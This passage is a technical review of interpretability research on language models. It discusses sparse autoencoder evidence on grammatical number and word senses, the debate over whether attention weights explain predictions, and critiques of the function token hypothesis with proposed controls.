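One atom in the embedding can therefore account for a large part of a grammatical choice the model makes several words later. At least for grammatical number, the embedding row contains a component that later layers use, as the selection account assumes for senses. An atom in Pythia's output matrix that favours plural verbs in English also favours the plural verbs "são" in Portuguese, "sont" in French and "hanno" in Italian, so it can't depend on English spelling.

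These interventions are much better evidence than the SAEs' reconstructions. The embedding SAEs explained 95.8 per cent of the variance for Gemma and 94.3 per cent for Llama, but SAEs for an untrained copy of Pythia explained about as much of its vectors as SAEs for the trained model did. Solinsky and Pakhomov calculate that an SAE with 8,192 atoms, using 32 at a time, could explain only about 6 per cent of Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions, but their calculation allows only atoms with one or two nonzero coordinates. By the rough method used earlier for GPT-2's matrix, atoms in random directions would explain about 60 per cent of the same noise.

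The plural atoms in Pythia also overlap in their effects. Eight of them each had an effect of about 0.2 or more when used to make "men" singular in prompts like "The men that the dog sees", and these effects add up to 3.6. If the atoms were independent parts of one signal, the total would be about 1. The atoms differ in topic, with one strongest for objects such as "balloons" and "lamps" and another for words about art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "saints". Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs often split one feature into several. Gemma and Llama each had one dominant plural atom.

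Almost all the atoms for grammatical number marked plurals. Across the three embedding matrices, only one atom with a sizeable effect marked singulars, and it was in Llama. "Man" seems to count as singular mainly because it lacks a plural component. If models treat word senses similarly, the row for "bank" might mark the riverside sense and leave the financial one as the default. A dictionary would then contain an atom only for the riverside sense.

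"Man" and "men" have different rows, so context doesn't need to select a number for either. A closer parallel to "bank" is "deer", which has one row for both numbers. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention "one deer" as a case in which the model might mark the singular with a different feature, because the row alone can't determine the number, but they did not test it. The next verb would make a good test, because it shows which number the model has assigned. If the row for "deer" has a plural component, and removing it makes "is" more likely than "are" after "The two deer in the park", then the row was supplying part of the number. If "are" is still more likely, "two" can supply the number without that component.

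### Attention as transport

When the prompt continues after the noun, attention has to carry the noun's number to the last token, where the model predicts the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes in Pythia, one directly from the noun to the last token and one through the token just after the noun, such as "that". When the noun was the last token, the model needed no attention to get its number.

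They also trained SAEs on the vectors that individual heads copy between positions. In prompts like "The man that the dog sees", a single atom accounted for more than half of the effect in about 54 per cent of the important connections between features. In these cases attention mostly copies a property that the noun's embedding row already had.

Attention also writes this property to tokens where it is unhelpful. When the main subject was plural, attention wrote an atom that favours plural verbs onto every token of the following relative clause. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the atom from "lawyers" favours a plural. Removing this atom from the last token made the model favour singular verbs more strongly. Like the money component in "river bank", the plural signal stays in the sum and can cause errors in later layers unless something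 counteracts it.

Pythia can lower a feature as well as raise one. In its main route to a plural verb, a plural noun reduces an atom that favours singular verbs by default. In another route, a plural noun reduces a singular atom that would otherwise have suppressed the plural-verb atom. These results don't show whether an attention head wrote a negative amount or a nonlinear layer caused the reductions.

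### Ambiguous words in later layers

Direct evidence on word senses comes from SAEs trained on the inner layers. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences in a pair contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in "the space between his teeth". They kept only words that form a single token in GPT-2 small, so that the embedding row is the same in both sentences.

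For each sentence, they found the SAE atom that responded most strongly at the word. Ideally, this top atom would stay the same when the meaning was the same and change when the meaning changed. They tested three public SAEs, from layer 4 of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Same top atom, same meaning | Same top atom, different meaning | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
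| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-2's top atom depends somewhat on meaning, but it stayed the same in most of the pairs where the meaning changed. In the other two models, the top atom had almost nothing to do with meaning. Gemma very likely separates the senses of common words by layer 20, so the measure is probably at fault. Minegishi and colleagues warn that the top atom may reflect something other than meaning, and the word form is an obvious candidate.

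To see what the top atoms represent, they calculated which tokens each one makes more likely in the output. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between teeth, the tokens included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The method worked less well for "ball" meaning a formal dance. Its top atom most increased the likelihood of "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics".

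Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. In layer 4, accuracy rose from 60 per cent with 6,144 atoms to 67 per cent with 49,152, and doubling the number again did not help. This agrees with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that a larger dictionary did not reduce the share of atoms that ignore a word's sense.

They ranked types of SAE by F1, which combines the share of same-meaning pairs that kept their top atom with the share of pairs keeping their top atom that had the same meaning. The standard ReLU type came first, ahead of TopK and of JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a threshold to zero. But an SAE that ignored meaning and always gave a word the same top atom would score 0.667. The TopK and JumpReLU scores listed for layer 4 range from 0.617 to 0.667, so none beats that baseline. The ReLU SAE scored 0.762, but it used an average of 531 atoms at a time to describe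 a vector of 768 numbers, which is hardly sparse.

### Where do the senses separate?

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish a word's meanings. They base this on specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs in which the top atom changed. Specificity rose from about the sixth layer of GPT-2 onward. Within layer 4, it was markedly higher for an SAE trained on the attention output than for SAEs trained on the MLP output or the residual stream.

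Specificity rises whenever the top atom changes, whatever the cause. The researchers point out that an SAE that activated atoms at random would score almost 1. When the meaning stayed the same, the top atom of their ReLU SAE also stayed the same in 90 per cent of pairs in layer 4, but in only 81 per cent in layer 6. With 24,576 atoms, overall accuracy was 66 per cent in layer 4 and 64 per cent in layer 6. The top atom may therefore depend more on context in layer 6 than in layer 4, but no more on meaning.

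The same problem affects the comparison between parts of a layer. The attention output corresponds to the second term in the sum at "bank", which includes the token's own vector only where a head attends to "bank" itself. It varies with the neighbouring words even when the sense stays the same. In the residual stream, every vector includes e_bank, which makes the same top atom more likely. The attention SAE also had a lower F1 score than the other two, as we would expect if its top atom often changed between sentences that used the same sense. The comparison therefore confirms that attention carries context, but it doesn't confirm that attention supplies the meaning.

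Other SAEs show what kind of information attention adds. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs of several model families with up to 2 billion parameters. Some atoms represented short-range context, some represented long-range context, and others were for induction, in which the model continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. A clue such as "river" could activate context atoms like these at "bank", whether it selects a sense already in the embedding or adds a new one.

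Kissane and colleagues also examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent have several unrelated roles. A head that attends from "bank" to "river" in one sentence may therefore do something unrelated to word senses in another.

### Attention weights and explanations

A large attention weight on "river" doesn't show that "river" supplies the meaning of "bank", because the weight α is only one factor in α W_OV e. As an invented example, suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "river" a weight of 0.1. If W_OV turns the embedding row for "the" into a vector of length 0.05 and the row for "river" into one of length 3, "the" contributes a vector of length 0.045 and "river" one of length 0.3. A large weight on the clue word also wouldn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict it.

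*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began a broader dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace mainly tested networks in which an LSTM reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer then takes a weighted average of its outputs. They argued that if the weights explained a prediction, the weights would agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights would change the prediction, but they found that neither was consistently true.

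For one negative film review, the attention weights appeared to single out the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that favoured "was" and led to the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their other result is more directly relevant to "bank". They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change in each word would affect the prediction. The average rank correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, both correlations rose to about 0.65. In that network, the weight on a position applies to one word, whereas the LSTM's vector at "waste" also contains information from neighbouring words.

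Transformers have the same problem after their first attention layer. An attention weight on the position of "river" in layer 6 applies to everything the previous five layers have added there, which may include information about other words. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes more generally that the input to an attention module is not necessarily the input to the model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without retraining the network that computes them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the network reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights can give the same result. Other explanations are therefore possible without the original one being wrong.

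Some of the tasks barely needed attention. When every position had equal weight, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. We can't learn much about attention by changing its weights in a task like that.

To test whether the learned weights contain useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without context. They compared these with equal weights, with weights that the simple network learned for itself, and with adversarial weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention. These are the F1 scores:

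| Task | Equal | Learned by simple network | From LSTM | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of short texts | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat equal weights on every task, and the adversarial weights did much worse on all but anaemia. The learned weights therefore pick out words that matter to the task, even though other weights could have produced the same predictions. Both studies' conclusions come from LSTMs with one attention layer, and attention weights are even easier to misinterpret in a transformer with many layers of heads.

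Later critics have mostly questioned whether attention weights should be used as explanations at all. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods instead, since these aim to measure how much each input word affects the prediction. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They considered only tasks in which attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention fails as an explanation even in these tasks. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to end soon.

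A more informative test for "river bank" would be to remove the contribution α W_OV e_river from the sum and measure whether the model's reading changes. This would show what the head does with "river", but not why the head attends to it. Solinsky and Pakhomov tried to explain one late head in Pythia-70m, which carried 56 per cent of the effect of a plural noun on a plural-verb atom at the last token. They removed each of an SAE's 1,024 atoms from the head's query in turn, and 11.0 per cent of these removals more than halved the connection. With random directions in place of the atoms, the figure was 11.6 per cent, so the atoms were no better than random directions at showing why the head attends to the noun.

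## Why do commas and articles activate so many features?

In a model's inner layers, commas and articles activate a large share of the atoms in an SAE, even though they have little meaning of their own and we would expect their embeddings to contain few concepts. In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) found that ten very common tokens together activated about three quarters of a dictionary with a million atoms.

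One proposed explanation is the function token hypothesis, which has two parts. The first is that when a model generates text, function tokens, such as commas and articles, activate the features from the context that best predict the next token. The second is that during training, having to predict the content tokens that follow function tokens makes the model learn more features.

Zhang and colleagues chose their function tokens by frequency alone. They counted a billion tokens from SlimPajama, a collection of text for training models, and took the most common ones until the set made up 40 per cent of all occurrences. This gave 122 function tokens, and they treated every other token as a content token. Most of the 122 are what a linguist would expect, such as the comma, "the" and "of". But the list also includes "people", "time", "new" and "said", along with digits and symbols from computer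 code.

### What the coverage figures count

The main experiment used Google's model Gemma2-9B and SAEs with 1,048,576 atoms, from the public collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe in *Gemma Scope* (2024). Zhang and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, and decomposed the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31. They then drew a graph with a single link between a token and each atom that was active on it, no matter how many times.

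Between 88 and 92 per cent of the atoms were active somewhere in the sample. These are the shares that the most common tokens activated:

| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.2% | 51.3% | 37.2% |
| Full stop and comma | 32.0% | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| The same and "the" | 36.9% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| The same and the newline | 39.7% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| All ten | 48.5% | 76.5% | 68.3% |

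The figure of 51.3 per cent covers every full stop in the sample combined. Any single full stop activates far less than half the dictionary, since the L0 is far smaller. Lieberum and colleagues released each SAE in several versions with different L0 values, and Zhang and colleagues don't state which version they used. For smaller SAEs at layer 20 of the same model, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* lists average L0 values that include 11 and 114, and Neuronpedia's *20-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* gives 68. If we take 68 as a rough guess, a single full stop activates about 0.0065 per cent of the dictionary.

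Every full stop has the same embedding row, so only context can explain why full stops activate half a million different atoms at layer 20. The coverage figures therefore fit the addition account better, at least for this token, and are not evidence that the embedding of a full stop is a sum of many concepts.

### How much of this is frequency?

A common token has more chances than a rare one to activate any given atom. In the SlimPajama counts, the full stop makes up 2.31 per cent of tokens, and a separate token that combines a full stop with a newline makes up another 0.91 per cent. Those counts use LLaMA-3.1's tokenizer. Gemma's probably splits the combined token in two, so the full stop would make up about 3.2 per cent of the sample, or 160,000 occurrences. With an L0 of 68, these would produce about 11 million activations, more than ten for every atom in the dictionary.

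Spread evenly at random, 11 million activations would reach practically every atom. Real atoms differ greatly in how often they are active, so a better baseline starts from each atom's own frequency. Suppose an atom is active c times in the whole sample, and that its activity has nothing to do with which token is present. The chance that at least one of those times falls on a full stop is

1 − (1 − 0.032)^c

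The table compares this with the chance for a content token that occurs 500 times in the sample:

| Times the atom is active | Chance at a full stop | Chance at the content token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0.05% |
| 22 | 51% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 324 | Over 99.9% | 3% |

An L0 of 68 means the average atom is active 324 times in 5 million tokens, though a few very active atoms probably raise that average a lot. If every atom were active only 22 times, the full stop would activate 51 per cent of them by chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each atom is active, so we can't tell whether the full stop activates more or fewer atoms than it would by chance. Anyone with their data could find out by summing the formula over all the atoms.

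No content token could have activated as much of the dictionary as the full stop did in this experiment. The rarest of the 122 function tokens makes up about 0.07 per cent of text, and content tokens are by definition rarer, so none should occur much more than 3,500 times in the sample. At 68 atoms per occurrence, 3,500 occurrences can activate at most 23 per cent of the dictionary, and only if no atom is active twice. With an L0 of 114, the limit is 38 per cent.

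If a content token occurred 160,000 times, it would produce the same 11 million activations, but possibly from fewer atoms. Zhang and colleagues show that "Tokyo" is concentrated in a few documents, while "of" is spread evenly across the collection. The contexts of "Tokyo" are therefore less varied, so we would expect them to activate fewer atoms at the same frequency. A fair control has to match both how often a token appears and how widely it is spread across documents.

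Zhang and colleagues did not run such a control, but they could easily do so with two words from their own list. The content word "new" and the function word "when" each make up 0.09 per cent of tokens, and they occur in 32.4 and 32.8 per cent of documents respectively. If "when" activated many more atoms than "new", frequency could not explain the difference, which would be evidence that function words have a special role. Another option is to compare 500 full stops, each from a different document, with 500 occurrences of a content word sampled the same way.

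Frequency does not explain all of the pattern. The full stop occurs equally often at every layer, yet its coverage rises from 23 per cent at layer 9 to 51 per cent at layer 20 and then falls. This may be because the three SAEs had different L0 values, or because more of the atoms at layer 9 respond to particular tokens, in which case most of them would never be active at a full stop. At layer 20, "of" adds 1.4 percentage points to the coverage of the more common tokens before it, while "and", which is about as common and comes earlier in the list, adds only 0.7. The word itself, or the kind of context it appears in, must therefore make some difference.

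### Steering the last newline

Zhang and colleagues used Gemma2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned version of the model, to show that function tokens pick up features from earlier words. They gave it the prompt "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?" and tracked two atoms, which they labelled "Speak Chinese" and "Russia". Each atom became active first at the matching word and then again at function tokens such as the colon, "the" and the newline. When the prompt asked about the UK instead, a UK atom became active at the same function tokens in place of the Russia atom.

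They found these atoms through the newline at the end of the prompt:

1. They took the model's activation vector at the newline after a prompt that called for the trait, such as answering in Chinese.
2. They added this vector to the newline's activation in 20 other prompts, one layer at a time, and chose the layer at which the model most often showed the trait. For all three atoms, this was layer 26.
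3. They decomposed the vector with an SAE, ranked its atoms by strength, and looked for the smallest number of top atoms that still produced the trait. The last atom in that set became the one for the trait.

Adding a single atom at the newline changed the model's answers. The model normally answered "Japan" to "Where is Mount Fuji?". It gave the same answer in Chinese with the "Speak Chinese" atom, and answered "Russia" with the "Russia" atom. The "Russia" atom also made it answer "Moscow State University" when asked to name a university, so the atom does more than make the word "Russia" more likely.

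This is good evidence that the atoms influence the output, but weak evidence about function tokens. The newline is the last position before the answer, and a model computes the next token from the vector at the last position, whichever token is there. If the prompt ended in "Fuji", adding the atom at "Fuji" would probably have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues did not test this or compare the newline with a content token earlier in the prompt. The atoms also seem to come from a smaller dictionary than the one used for the coverage figures, because Lieberum and colleagues list no million-atom SAE for layer 26.

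In the case study, attention brings the topic of a sentence to a token whose embedding row is unrelated to that topic. This makes sense because the model has to predict the next token. "Harry" is a strong clue that "Potter" comes next, but a full stop gives almost no information about the next sentence, so a good prediction there depends on information from earlier words.

### Does predicting the next content word drive learning?

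For the second part of the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on SlimPajama's 627 billion tokens. One had 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and the other had 1.5 billion parameters and only 2 layers. They divided the predictions into four groups by the type of the current token and the type of the next one:

| Current token | Next token | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 8B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
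| Function | Content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 0.61 |
| Content | Content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 0.61 |
| Function | Function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| Content | Function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 0.26 |

Both models learned to predict function tokens early, but content tokens that follow function tokens stayed the hardest to predict throughout. The paper concludes that predicting these content tokens dominates training and causes function tokens to collect predictive features from the context.

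These losses are group averages, and a group's share of the total loss also depends on its size. Function tokens make up 40 per cent of the text. For the first group to account for half of the 8B model's total loss, a content token would have to follow about 86 per cent of function tokens. Sequences such as "of the" and ", and" are common, so the actual percentage may well be lower.

A high loss also doesn't mean that there is a lot to learn. Many different words can follow "the", and no model can predict them all. Content tokens may be easier to predict after other content tokens partly because many of them finish a word that the previous token began. The larger model's advantage also depended on the type of the next token, and hardly at all on whether the current one was a function or content token. After both types, it improved by 0.61 on content tokens and by about 0.25 on function tokens.

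Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on checkpoints of the smaller model from 3,000, 50,000 and 130,000 training steps, and found more active atoms at each later checkpoint. To keep reconstruction quality similar, they lowered the penalty for using atoms from 10 to 4 and then to 2.5. A weaker penalty allows more atoms to be active, so it may account for some of the growth. The experiment shows that features accumulate while the model learns to predict content tokens, but it doesn't show that the predictions after function tokens cause them to. Researchers could test that by leaving those predictions out of the training loss and checking whether the model still learns as many features.

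*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) uses a training design that would help separate the possible causes. It changes only the function words of English. One version replaces all 116 function words with five, one for each grammatical category, so that each becomes much more frequent. Another shuffles which function word appears in each position, and another moves them away from phrase boundaries. We could build the token–atom graph for a model trained on each version. Coverage should be highest for the five common words if it depends on frequency, and should fall when the words move if it depends on marking phrase boundaries.

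### Replacing and inserting function tokens

A separate question is whether models use the information that function tokens collect. Dangal and Shakya (2026) suggest in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that function tokens might act as a chain of relays, each passing on information from the words just before it. To test this, they chose a content word for the model to predict and replaced all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it with newlines. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen content tokens. They measured how much the probability of the correct word fell.

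The table gives the share of distances at which replacing function tokens did more damage than the control:

| Replaced tokens | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 35% | 38% | 10% |
| Prepositions | 35% | 0% | 76% |
| Punctuation | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Only prepositions in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, clearly fit the relay idea. When Dangal and Shakya replaced prepositions in the last 50 tokens, the probability of the right word fell by 0.094, compared with 0.063 when they replaced content tokens. In the last five tokens, replacing content tokens lowered the probability more, by 0.126 compared with 0.064 for prepositions. The paper lists the result at 25 tokens as significant evidence for prepositions, but its figures for that distance show slightly more damage from the control. Repeating the experiment with the same settings could change the average damage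 by a factor of two.

Replacing commas and full stops with newlines did more damage than the control in only one of 62 comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose coverage figures were highest for punctuation. They also found the newline, another function token, to be active for a wide range of atoms, so the model may have used it in the same way as the punctuation it replaced. A rare, meaningless token would be a better replacement, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge.

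A second experiment added commas. The most successful method put one between any two neighbouring content words, which the paper describes as an approximation to clause boundaries. The approximation is loose, since it turns "old house" into "old, house". The control inserted the same number of random content tokens at random places. With an 80-token window in GPT-2, the probability of the right word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random tokens, about four times as much. The differences were significant for most distances in GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B.

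Dangal and Shakya take this as evidence that commas help a model retain context. But the figures seem to show that adding commas made predictions slightly worse than leaving the text unchanged, though less so than adding random words. The random words also weren't in the same positions as the commas, and a stray content word disrupts a sentence more than a stray comma does. Position does seem to matter, since commas at fixed intervals of 10 or 20 tokens generally worked less well than commas between content words. To separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position, the random words would have to go in the same places as the commas.

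The results for LLaMA-3.2-3B look more like a real benefit. With a 50-token window, commas moved the right word up an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 for random words. But the ranking covers about 128,000 tokens, and the probabilities changed by only about one in 100,000. A word that rises by thousands of places must have started with a low rank, and its rank may still have been low afterwards.

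The same study tested whether models do better when they attend more to function tokens. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention score of every function token before the softmax. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the attention on function tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. The change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and in OPT-1.3B small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones. They conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. That is plausible, but the change applied to every head in every layer, including heads that may work better when they attend to a content word, so it could have hidden a benefit from the few heads that do read function tokens.

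### Punctuation as a store of context

If a full stop collects information about its sentence, later tokens might get that information from the full stop instead of the words. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests this by setting the vectors at some positions to zero and checking whether the model can still answer a question. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when nearly everything except the full stops and question marks was set to zero, but collapsed when only those marks were.

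The first result is more convincing, because the information needed for the answer must have been in the vectors that remained. But if the question mark comes just before the answer, its vector would contain some of that information by the later layers anyway. Keeping the full stops and removing the question mark would show how much the full stops contribute. The collapse in the opposite test is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which unusually large activations often occur at full stops and newlines. Setting those activations to zero could disrupt the model even if they contained nothing about the sentence.

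The pattern was also much weaker in newer models. In the DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient only in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In the Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. Gemma can apparently get the same information from other tokens, so punctuation may be one of several places where it stores a summary of the text.

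A more practical approach is to delete the tokens from the text. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing punctuation and common function words consistently lowered accuracy, especially on BABILong-4k, which tests whether a model can find small facts in a long text. In one version, GPT-4o deleted only the words and marks it judged unnecessary to the meaning. This reduces the risk of making the text ambiguous, but the text is still ungrammatical and unlike most of the tested model's training data. The model might do worse for that reason, even if it stored nothing in the commas.

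Zhang and colleagues also point to SepLLM, a method that speeds up language models by compressing each segment of text into the separator that follows it. The model keeps its stored vectors for the separators and discards those for the words between them. This can work only if a separator's vector can hold a useful summary of the preceding words. An ordinary model still has access to every word, so it may not rely on such summaries as much.

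### The rows for function tokens

All these experiments concern vectors that already include context, or the effect of changing the text, so they provide little evidence about the embedding rows for function tokens. For static word vectors, Arora and colleagues' theory relates a word's vector to its average context. If a word appears everywhere, that average is close to the average of all text. The comma occurs in 95 per cent of SlimPajama's documents, so hardly any topic should stand out in its vector. This fits Arora and colleagues' view that stopwords help produce the atoms that made no sense.

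A transformer's row for "the" serves a different purpose, because the first layers must be able to identify the word and its grammatical role from it. If rows are sums of shared concepts, "the", "this" and "his" might have one atom in common, and prepositions might share another. Each function token would instead have its own direction if its row were only a label.

Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* includes experimental SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B's token embeddings. For a first look, someone could use these to count the atoms that each of the 122 rows uses and check which other tokens use the same ones. The choice between frequency and equal weighting matters a lot for these rows. They would make up about 40 per cent of the training data if weighted by frequency, and 122 atoms could copy them all. With equal weighting, they would make up less than a tenth of one per cent, and the SAE would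 gain very little from learning atoms for articles or prepositions.
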